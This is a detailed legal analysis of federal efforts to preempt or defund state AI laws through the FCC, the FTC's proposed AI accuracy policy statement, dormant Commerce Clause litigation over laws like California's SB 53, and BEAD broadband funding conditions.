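The advocates' argument is sound, but it refutes a claim that Trump did not make. Bullock acknowledged this about the order, and Public Citizen did so about the leaked draft. A judge who struck down a state law at the Attorney General's request would be applying the Constitution or a federal statute, which is consistent with the first premise. A state law that legislators repeal to keep a federal grant has not been preempted. The advocates therefore need separate answers to the lawsuits and the funding threats.

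One ground Trump suggested for lawsuits was that "existing Federal regulations" already preempt some state AI laws. Bullock expected the AI Litigation Task Force to find "slim pickings" there, because little federal AI regulation existed for state laws to conflict with. He also reasoned that companies could bring such cases themselves, and in December 2025 he knew of none that had done so against the most prominent laws. The lack of such cases is only modest evidence that the argument is weak, because a company may prefer not to sue a state that regulates it, and several of the laws had only just taken effect or had not yet done so.

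The argument is stronger against sections 6 and 7 of the order, in which Trump asked two agencies to provide the missing federal law. Whether they can depends on what Congress has authorized them to regulate.

### The FCC and the Communications Act

Trump did not name a statute that would allow the FCC to adopt the AI disclosure standard in section 6 of the order, and Bullock could not find one. The nearest precedent he found was the Biden administration's controversial attempt to make frontier developers report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department has traditionally used its power under that Act, and the FCC has no comparable power.

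This leaves the Communications Act, under which the FCC regulates telephone and broadcasting companies. The act gives the FCC some power to preempt state laws on "telecommunications services" and "information services". According to Bullock, precedents clearly establish that AI systems are neither.

The statutory definitions help explain why. Telecommunications means sending information that a user chooses to a place the user chooses, without changing its form or content. A telephone company does this when it carries a call, but a chatbot composes its own answer instead of delivering the user's message to someone else.

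An information service is a closer fit, judging by the wording alone. The act defines it as a capability for generating, storing, transforming or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications", and someone could describe an online chatbot that way. But classifying AI as an information service would not help the FCC much. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, because it had given up the authority it needed when it classified broadband as an information service. Frontier AI safety laws are even further from what the FCC regulates than net neutrality laws are. They govern how developers report accidents and assess a model's dangers, including those that arise while the model is still inside the company.

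Two recent court rulings make a creative reading of the Communications Act less likely to succeed. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to throw out the FCC's net neutrality rules.

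The other change is the major questions doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. Courts are especially suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old statute. The FCC has never claimed significant authority over AI development, and Congress last overhauled the Communications Act in 1996. With *Chevron* overruled, the FCC would need the better reading of the statute, and under the major questions doctrine it might also have to show that Congress clearly authorized it to act.

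Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock calls a "staunch supporter" of preempting state AI laws, concluded in a long paper on the FCC's options that it was "highly unlikely the FCC will succeed" and called the effort "a Quixotic exercise in futility". His view carries particular weight because he would have preferred a different answer. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, who is on the other side of the policy debate, reached essentially the same conclusion.

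When the draft leaked, Bullock suggested that section 6 might mean only that the FCC and David Sacks would write a standard for Congress to enact. That would solve the problem of authority, but it would depend on Congress, which had already refused to act.

### The FCC's inquiry into state AI laws

The FCC had begun exploring preemption before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was looking at whether it could block "heavy handed" state AI laws, as Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported. That month the FCC asked about state and local limits on AI as part of a wider inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks.

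The inquiry concerned section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars states and localities from preventing a company, outright or in effect, from providing telecommunications services. Industry groups urged the FCC to read the section as a broad power to preempt state AI requirements that could interfere with those services, according to PYMNTS. That theory is plausible for a few laws. If a state banned the software a telephone company uses to route calls, for example, the company could fairly argue that the ban kept it from providing service. It is much harder to see how a duty to publish a safety framework would do so.

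In December 2025, 23 attorneys general told the FCC to abandon the idea of preempting state AI laws. They listed state laws such as those on AI-assisted rent setting, consumer scams and automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The group was bipartisan. The list in Robinson+Cole's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* includes Tennessee and Utah, which both have Republican attorneys general.

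On 18 December, EPIC, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and the media reform group Free Press also filed comments. They argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI laws, and that preemption would be unwise and unpopular. EPIC (2026) reports that it filed similar comments of its own on 15 January.

When Carr was asked in early 2026 whether agencies like the FCC could preempt state law, he noted that the order told the FCC to open a proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported. His 90 days to open it had not started, because they run from the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, which was late. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign that the FCC had opened the proceeding on a disclosure standard.

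The older inquiry did move forward. On 25 June 2026 the FCC proposed rules under section 253 to stop "excessive delays, fees, and other barriers" to wired networks (FCC, 2026). These are the usual complaints of companies that need permits to lay cable. Commissioner Anna Gomez likewise described a conflict between providers in a hurry and local governments with many requests to process (*Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, 2026). She mentioned AI as a reason to build faster networks. The last round of comments closed on 5 November, according to the Federal Register notice (FCC, *Build America*, 2026).

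### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC has gone further, though its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, missed the order's March deadline for a policy statement. After a 2 to 0 vote, the commission released a proposed statement on 1 July 2026. The Federal Register published it on 7 July as FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by the end of the month. As far as the public record shows, it was still a proposal in early December.

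The proposal relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies lead customers to believe, openly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows, so a company deceives its customers if it secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes are not deceptive, because they come from the limits of the technology.

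The FTC then argues for preemption in two steps. First, a company cannot excuse deception by pointing to a state law that required it. Second, a state law that requires deception conflicts with section 5 and is therefore preempted. The commission admits that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause, so it relies on implied conflict. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The words "to the extent it conflicts" leave open whether there is any conflict.

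Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026, about seven weeks before the FTC published its proposal. The FTC objected that the original law made companies avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group even where nobody intended one. That duty extended to impacts from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. The FTC saw a similar problem in the new law, because a developer might be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains the FTC's worry that a company would suppress a correct result in favor of one that avoids a disparate impact.

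### Could Colorado's law require a deceptive act?

The FTC's argument is strongest in a hypothetical case where a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The most accurate version rejects many more applicants from one ethnic group, so the developer adjusts it to narrow the gap, which makes it slightly less accurate. If the developer still advertises the model as the most accurate available, the bank can reasonably complain that the model is less accurate than advertised.

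SB 24-205 may not have required the adjustment, because it covered only "unlawful" discrimination, a word on which Bullock put great weight. If the gap in loan approvals was legal, the ban did not cover it. If the gap was illegal, some other valid law already prohibited it, and the developer would have had to deal with it even without SB 24-205. On this reading, the Colorado ban could require an untruthful output only when another law already did.

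In employment, that other law is often a federal one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that have a disparate impact unless the employer can justify them as necessary for the job. If adjusting a model to comply with Title VII were deceptive in itself, the FTC Act would forbid what another federal statute requires, and courts try hard to avoid reading federal statutes as conflicting. Bullock's argument was about the original law, so it protects SB 26-189 only to the extent that the new law also limits liability to discrimination that is already illegal.

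The FTC also has to show deception, which under its own precedents requires a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. An adjusted output does not meet that test if the developer tells customers about the adjustment. Bullock made this point in December 2025, and the FTC's proposal largely accepts it. A company can avoid liability with a clear and prominent disclosure, though not with boilerplate in the terms of service. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be enough.

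This concession undermines the claim of conflict. In the loan example, the developer could adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and disclose the adjustment to satisfy the FTC. The Colorado ban doesn't prohibit that disclosure, and SB 24-205 required extensive disclosures. A state law would make it impossible to comply with both only if it required a company to mislead its customers and prohibited it from disclosing that.

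Campbell and the other attorneys general went further, arguing that customers would not be misled even without a special disclosure. They said people generally expect products to comply with the law, and an employer buying a screening tool does not want one that breaks it. They cited a company that paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older job applicants. They also cited a February 2026 settlement between Trump's own Justice Department and a company over AI-generated job advertisements that excluded American workers. This argument is good for tools that make decisions about people, but less convincing for a chatbot that answers factual questions, whose users may well have no particular law in mind.

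The FTC's remaining option is obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests the commission might argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC could make this argument without finding a company that cannot obey both laws. But Congress passed the ban on deception to protect consumers, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. The FTC encouraged states to pass those laws, according to a letter from TechFreedom (2026), a free-market technology think tank. A court would have to find that this long partnership left no room for a state rule against discrimination.

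Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Joe Biden, the commission took nearly the opposite view of the same statute, warning that selling racially biased algorithms could itself be unfair or deceptive. The new theory will probably fail, but no court has ruled on it.

### A statement that binds no one

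Even if the theory were correct, the policy statement would not preempt state law. A policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance from an agency", according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). It tells the public how an agency plans to use powers it already has. Ferguson has criticized agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". TechFreedom quoted those words back to him in March and warned that the order's aim was for states to accept the FTC's position without contesting it.

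The attorneys general argued more broadly that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts a state law, and that the FTC has no authority to declare it. They are right that the FTC's opinion does not settle the matter. But the proposal can be read as a prediction of what a court would hold, and they spend less of their letter on whether that prediction is wrong. Their comparison with the cigarette law shows that the FTC Act lacks an express preemption clause, which the commission had already admitted. Their citation of *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985) is more useful. In that case the Supreme Court was reluctant to infer preemption merely because an agency had regulated a subject in detail, and the FTC has no detailed AI rules.

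The statement could still change behavior. Bullock expected companies to cite it in court when they challenge state laws. Legislators may also not want to sponsor a bill that a federal agency has called preempted. Westword, a Denver newspaper, published a forecast that the dispute would push states toward "a more niche" set of AI laws, on subjects with bipartisan support such as deepfakes and children's safety.

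The FTC's theory threatens frontier AI safety laws less than it threatens Colorado's law. But it could affect safety work if someone argued that a model's refusal to help build a weapon serves a goal the user did not request. The attorneys general raised that example and replied that such limits protect the public without making a model less accurate. Developers also advertise these limits. SB 53 and the RAISE Act push large developers to disclose more, since both require them to publish how they reduce catastrophic risk. Such disclosure is close to the remedy the FTC recommends.

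Civil rights and digital rights groups also opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) denied in its own comment that a company might break federal law by complying with state AI laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a joint comment on the same day.

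The attorneys general were less united than they had been on the FCC's inquiry. Tennessee and Utah had signed the December letter, but neither joined the July comment, and Democrats led all 21 offices that signed it. One likely reason is that the FCC's inquiry threatened every kind of state AI law, including the child-safety laws that many Republicans support, while the FTC singled out a law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock had wondered in December 2025 who would have standing to defend Colorado's law if the state's attorney general declined to. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, signed the July comment, which suggests that the state would defend the law's replacement.

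## Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce unlawfully?

The first argument that Trump suggested to the AI Litigation Task Force relies on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". Unlike the FCC and FTC theories, it does not require a federal statute that a state AI law contradicts. The clause does not expressly limit the states, but since the early 1800s the Supreme Court has inferred a limit. Lawyers call it the dormant Commerce Clause because it restricts states even where Congress is "dormant" and has passed no law on the subject. A court could block a state AI law that it found in breach of this limit, even though Congress has twice declined to block such laws.

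### Three limits on the states

The least disputed part of the doctrine bars a state from discriminating against businesses from other states. New Jersey could not close its landfills to out-of-state garbage, for instance, and Hawaii could not give a tax break only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. A discriminatory law survives only if the state shows that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no neutral rule would achieve that purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

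The doctrine also limits a state's control over conduct in other states. For example, Connecticut could not make out-of-state beer merchants promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. It is unclear how much else this principle forbids.

The third limit applies to laws that treat all companies alike but put an undue burden on trade between states. The leading case is *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A company grew cantaloupes in Arizona and trucked them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them in Arizona, which would have required a second plant costing about $200,000. The state wanted buyers to know that such good melons came from Arizona. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that an even-handed law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce stands unless the burden is "clearly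 excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" in this test, known as Pike balancing, favors the states.

### The argument from Andreessen Horowitz

In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz published the best-known version of the case against state AI laws, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy, two of the firm's executives, conceded that few AI bills discriminate against other states, so they relied on the other two limits. They wanted Congress to govern the national market for AI models and states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud.

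They reason that because a developer trains one model for the whole country, one state's rules on training in effect bind everyone. Perault and Ramaswamy gave the example of a developer in Washington State that has no dealings with New York. They argued that, under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed that June, the developer could be liable if another company used its model in a service offered in New York.

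The developer also could not easily avoid the law. Anyone can download and adapt an open-source model, so its developer cannot keep it out of a particular state. A company that gives its chatbot away cannot respond by raising its price. A company that published its risk statement only in New York would probably break the New York law.

Perault and Ramaswamy also doubted that these laws make anyone safer. They wrote that a malicious developer could complete all the required protocols and disclosures and still sell a dangerous product, and that work on catastrophic risks could divert staff and money from more routine safety problems.

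Perault and Ramaswamy are right about training, but the rest of their argument is weaker when applied to frontier AI safety laws. They wrote mainly on behalf of start-ups, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover few of those. They said the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision" that strengthened protection against harmful AI, but they also said it required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". They offered no evidence that safety procedures fail, arguing only that it was unclear whether the procedures lead to better outcomes.

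### How the Justices divided over pork

Bullock replied in November 2025 that the argument was "legally meritless" against the laws named in the leaked draft, which included SB 53. His main authority was the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork, wherever it was produced, from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The Court let the ban stand, although the producers estimated that they would need $290 million to $348 million in new capital and that each pig would cost 9.2 percent more to raise.

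In *Ross*, all nine Justices refused to adopt an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders. A challenger therefore cannot win just by showing that a California law affects a product that Texans use.

Bullock read the decision to mean that state laws are generally safe unless they purposefully discriminate. That describes Gorsuch's own position better than the Court's. The Justices disagreed about whether judges can apply Pike balancing to a law like this and whether the producers had described a burden heavy enough to require it.

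| Justices | Can judges weigh the burden against the benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider |

Pike balancing therefore survived by six votes to three. Five Justices also thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, did not think a judge could compare farmers' costs with Californians' objections to cruelty. An AI company that showed a substantial burden could still challenge a state law on this ground, because six of the Justices who decided *Ross* were willing to weigh such a burden against a law's benefits.

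The opening for *Pike* claims is narrow. The five Justices who voted to dismiss the suit also joined a passage that ties *Pike* closely to discrimination, and they urged "extreme caution" before striking down a state law on these grounds. The Congressional Research Service concluded that challengers would now have to allege discrimination before a court would weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That seems to go too far, because the Justices acknowledged in the same passage that the Court has left the "courtroom door open" to claims about non-discriminatory burdens.

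It is also unclear which opinion lower courts should follow. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan found no substantial burden because producers could change how they raised all their pigs, separate out the pork bound for California, or leave that market. Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed with this reasoning but regarded it as controlling. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said this leaves a lower-court judge in a "tricky position", because five Justices rejected the view that may bind the judge.

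Writers on both sides have been imprecise about how many Justices supported each point. Perault and Ramaswamy said a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four Justices did. Bullock quoted Gorsuch's line that policy choices like these "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives", which comes from a part of the opinion that only Thomas and Barrett joined.

Still, even some critics of far-reaching state laws think judges are becoming less willing to police them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) complained that recent decisions, including *Ross*, signal "a significant retreat." The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* objects to comparisons with older technologies, because AI involves interstate commerce much more than they did. That could make the burden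 heavier, but pork was a national market too, and the pork producers lost in *Ross* even though Kavanaugh thought it practically impossible for farmers to sort pigs by destination.

### How far courts trust a safety claim

Bullock argued that the laws would survive even if a court applied *Pike* balancing. In *Pike*, the Court noted that it was not dealing with "state legislation in the field of safety", where it had long accepted local regulation. The Arizona law in that case was meant to ensure that the state got credit for its melons, whereas SB 53 aims to prevent mass deaths. Bullock doubted that any federal court would replace a legislature's judgment about such a law with its own.

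But courts do not accept every safety claim. The Court took the phrase about safety from *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), which struck down a safety law limiting the length of trains. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), it struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which were standard elsewhere in the Midwest. Iowa argued that shorter trucks were safer, and in the a16z interview Mezzina summarized the Court's response as "we just don't believe you".

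A company challenging SB 53 could cite both cases, but they differ from a dispute over AI in two ways. Trains and trucks physically carry trade across state lines, and the Court has shown special concern for them. Judges could also examine long trucks' record on the road. No comparable record exists for frontier models, because the disasters SB 53 is meant to prevent are rare by nature. The pork producers conceded in *Ross* that states may often legislate against "imperfectly understood" health risks.

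Andreessen Horowitz has since acknowledged the problem of proof in *The Evidence Gap*, where Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that judges "almost never have the data" to do Pike balancing well. They proposed that legislatures publish an estimate of costs and benefits with every AI bill, and that federal economists analyze suspect state laws. They feared that without such data courts would uphold some bad laws and strike down some good ones. Because a law stands unless its burden is clearly excessive, courts are more likely to uphold bad laws than to strike down good ones, and the shortage of evidence mostly helps the states.

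### SB 53 and two developers

Suppose two developers each earn more than $500 million a year and offer a chatbot nationwide. One is based in San Francisco and trains its models there, and the other does the same in Austin, Texas. SB 53 requires both to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and notify California of critical safety incidents.

Neither company could show discrimination, because both have the same duties. The Austin developer would struggle even to allege a hidden protectionist motive. Pork producers could say that California had put most of the cost on out-of-state producers, but several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California.

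Only the Austin developer can object that SB 53 regulates conduct outside California, because it trains and tests in Texas and must disclose how. The San Francisco developer does that work in California. In the a16z interview, Mezzina contrasted the actual pork law, which banned certain sales in California, with an imaginary one that made it illegal to raise pigs cruelly in another state if the pork later reached California. He thought the imaginary law would still raise "serious questions" after *Ross*. SB 53 resembles the imaginary law in one respect, because its text imposes duties on anyone who trains a large enough model and does not require a sale or a user in California.

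A court could solve this problem by reading the act to cover only developers that offer models in California. Allon Kedem, another lawyer in the interview, said courts might read broadly worded AI laws this way to avoid a constitutional conflict. The act would still cover the Austin developer, whose position is much like that of an Iowa farmer who sells pork in California.

The developer would have a better case if it blocked every user in California and the state tried to fine it anyway. It could cite a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, described in the American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*. That court struck down a Minnesota law on the prices drug manufacturers charge wholesalers, because the sales took place outside Minnesota. But the ruling does not bind courts in California or Texas.

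A third lawyer in the interview, William Jay, objected to laws that bar a company from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. He called this "the camel's nose into the tent", because a company would need that state's permission to do business nationally. SB 53 is milder because a developer does not need the state's approval to release a model, though it must publish its report on its own website by then.

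The two companies would have much the same undue-burden claim, and it would be weak. They must write documents, keep the promises in them and meet deadlines, but frontier developers already published similar protocols before SB 53. The pork producers faced hundreds of millions of dollars in new costs, and four Justices still found no substantial burden. Publishing a framework for California also doesn't change the model for users in Texas.

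The Congressional Research Service pointed out that *Ross* left open how courts should treat states that make conflicting demands, but a company can obey all of the existing frontier AI safety laws. For example, a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for incident reports also meets California's. SB 53 would probably survive all three challenges, though a court might rule that California cannot apply it to a developer with no connection to the state.

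### A law that would probably fail

If California amended SB 53 to exempt developers headquartered in the state, an Austin company would still have to publish a framework and report incidents, while its San Francisco rival would not. Bullock thought such a law would likely be unconstitutional if its purpose was to favor in-state companies.

A court could strike down the exemption without Pike balancing. California would have to show that the exemption served a legitimate purpose that no neutral rule could achieve. California could hardly do so, because a model trained in San Francisco is as dangerous as the same model trained in Austin, and the original SB 53 is a neutral rule.

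A state could also discriminate less openly. For example, California might require every developer, wherever it is, to test its models at a laboratory in California. The rule would sound even-handed but resemble Arizona's demand for a local packing plant. The Court wrote in *Pike* that it had found this kind of burden "virtually per se illegal", even where a state had a legitimate interest. A legislature might pass such a law to build up a local AI testing industry. Bullock, who had not reviewed every state bill, thought it entirely possible that the AI Litigation Task Force would find at least one state law it could defeat.

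### Can a company tailor AI to each state?

The claim that one state's rule governs everyone has been made before about internet law. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online, partly because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. Technology has since undermined that reasoning. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites and recognized how much the internet had changed. Although *Paxton* was a free speech case, the essay argues that its logic also applies to interstate commerce, because companies can now detect a user's location and adjust a service to local law.

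This is a good answer for AI services because a company can turn off a feature in Illinois, or show Utah users a notice that they are talking to a machine. Mezzina gave the similar example of a California law on closed captions for videos on CNN's website. California defended the law by arguing that CNN could detect visitors from the state and show captions only to them.

The answer does not work as well for training. If a state banned some type of training data, a developer would have to train a second model for that state, at great expense, or follow the ban everywhere. Filters and instructions could adjust a finished model, but they would not change what it was trained on. The developer of an open-source model cannot control where it is used once people download it. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses services and platforms and does not address either problem. It also asserts that state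 AI laws do not purport to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 53.

SB 53 largely avoids the difficulty because it does not tell developers how to train a model. If a developer voluntarily promises in its framework to hold back a model that fails a test, however, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, and a delayed release affects users in every state. The RAISE Act bill that Perault and Ramaswamy attacked was more open to this objection. They feared it could block a release outright if a model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act follows SB 53's approach.

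A state rule might be constitutional even if a company cannot limit its compliance to that state. Under the four-Justice opinion in *Ross*, a company can always follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, and losing its preferred way of working is not a substantial burden. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, was troubled that the pork law would force even farmers who did not want to sell in California to comply. Developers of open-source models are closest to that position, so they would be the best plaintiffs against a state law on training. They would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the law's benefits.

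### Other routes and a first lawsuit

Challengers could turn to other parts of the Constitution if the dormant Commerce Clause fails them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas traced the ban on regulating other states' affairs to several provisions, including the Import-Export Clause, in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). Kavanaugh had raised that clause and others in *Ross*. Jay suggested the Due Process Clause, which prevents a state from punishing conduct to which it has no valid connection, though he noted that the Supreme Court had not needed to decide such a case in a long time. All these theories are stronger for a developer with no ties to the regulating state than for one with millions of customers there.

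In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds, as Ramaswamy and Perault reported. The Colorado law was an easier target than SB 53 because its ban on algorithmic discrimination could require a developer to change a product, not just publish documents about it. *Artificial Authority* (2025), a law journal article that also criticized the administration's methods, had already named the Colorado law as the kind that invites scrutiny under the doctrine. Colorado has since replaced that law with SB 26-189, so a challenger would now have to target the new one.

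## Can Washington withhold money from states that regulate AI?

A state could lose federal money over an AI law even if the law survives every constitutional challenge. The federal government may attach conditions to its grants, and the administration would only have to prove that it has the power to set the condition, not that federal law preempts the state's law or that the state's law burdens interstate commerce.

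The order puts about $21 billion in BEAD non-deployment funds at risk under section 5(a), and other discretionary grants at risk under section 5(b). Bullock put federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, so section 5(b) could affect far more money. But he expected most of those discretionary grants to be safe, because Congress never anticipated that agencies would withhold them over AI laws. Some statutes, however, may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason.

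### How BEAD divides its money

Congress created BEAD in 2021 and set the formula for each state's share in the U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment*. The formula gives every state $100 million and divides most of the remaining money in proportion to the number of homes and businesses in each state without adequate internet service. To draw on its share, a state submits plans to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program. If a state does not use its full share in time, NTIA must divide the remainder among other states by the same formula.

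NTIA has some discretion when it reviews a plan. McGrail (2026) explained in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the agency must find that the proposed use of the money is in "the public interest", serves the purposes of the act and fits one of six categories. Five of these cover work such as building networks, mapping coverage and helping people get online. The sixth is any use that NTIA finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program".

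The $21 billion pool dates from June 2025, when NTIA dropped several Biden-era rules, including a preference for fiber-optic cable, and made states choose internet providers again. It also withdrew approval for non-deployment projects such as digital literacy programs. Roth, the head of NTIA, has called the leftover money "savings". In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026), four House Democrats objected that the money already belongs to the states. The reallocation rule supports their claim, since it sends one state's unused money to other states rather than back to the Treasury. But the same rule would give California's share to states like Texas if NTIA could lawfully reject California's plan.

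### What the Supreme Court requires of a spending condition

The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had passed a law withholding 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota sued and lost. The Supreme Court held that a spending condition must serve the general welfare, be clear to the states, relate to the purpose of the federal program and not require a state to violate the Constitution. It also must not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion".

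The rule about clarity comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities argued that the state owed them better care because it had accepted federal money under a statute that listed patients' rights. The Court compared such a grant to a contract and reasoned that a state cannot knowingly accept terms it is unaware of. Congress must therefore state its conditions "unambiguously", and the Court found that it had not done so in that statute.

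In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court for the first time found a condition on federal funding to states too coercive. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and a state that refused to take part risked losing all its existing federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head".

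Congress wrote the disputed statute in all three cases. Section 5 of the order is different because Trump asked agencies to impose conditions that Congress had not enacted. A court would first ask whether Congress gave NTIA the power to impose them.

### Would a condition on AI laws pass?

The administration can make a reasonable case for withholding the money. Congress used broad terms like "public interest", made the money available only after NTIA approves a state's plans, and exempted the agency's decisions from most judicial review. NTIA could also announce the AI condition before any state accepted the leftover money, so no state could claim it had no warning.

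McGrail thought the states had the better reading. He is policy lead and senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, and worked at the Commerce Department under Biden, so he is not neutral. But his argument relies mainly on the statute's text. NTIA has to decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, so it judges what a state will buy with the money. It can reject a plan that costs too much or uses poor technology. If it could also reject a state because of its other laws, Congress's formula would mean little. On that reading, McGrail pointed out, the agency could also withhold money from states with strict cryptocurrency laws, because cryptocurrency needs fast connections too.

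McGrail also argued that the administration could not rely on ambiguity in the statute. The statute never mentions AI, and under *Pennhurst* a state must be able to find the condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. Publishing the condition in advance would not meet that requirement. If it did, any agency could invent a condition and satisfy the Court by announcing it. He also expected judges to apply the major questions doctrine, since the administration would be using a broadband program to settle a national dispute over AI. He admitted that courts have mostly applied that doctrine to regulations, not grants.

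The requirement that a condition relate to the program is less of an obstacle. Trump told the Commerce Department to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD networks. The theory is that people want fast internet partly to use AI, so state laws that hold AI back will reduce demand for the networks. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously", because a disclosure law for AI companies would hardly affect whether internet providers can build. In *Dole*, the Court accepted a link between highway money and the drinking age because young people were driving to states with lower drinking ages and having accidents, but SB 53 has no comparable effect on broadband. McGrail called the question close, but thought a judge who accepted the link when reading the BEAD statute would accept it under the Constitution too.

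McGrail expected the administration to meet *Dole*'s other requirements. Promoting AI plausibly serves the general welfare, and a state would not violate the Constitution by repealing an AI law. Whether the threat is coercive depends largely on how much money a state would lose.

### The sums for California and West Virginia

McGrail estimated West Virginia's non-deployment funds at 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget, or about $570 million. NTIA allocated California about $1.86 billion in 2023, and the state accepted $1.4 billion for construction in November 2026. That leaves roughly $460 million, compared with a 2025–26 state budget of about $321 billion.

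| State or case | Money at stake | Share of state budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota in *Dole* | 5 percent of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5 percent | Court upheld the condition |
| California under section 5(a) | About $460 million, once | About 0.14 percent | No ruling |
| West Virginia under section 5(a) | About $570 million, once | About 2.8 percent | No ruling |
| States in *NFIB* | All federal Medicaid money | More than 10 percent | Court found the threat coercive |

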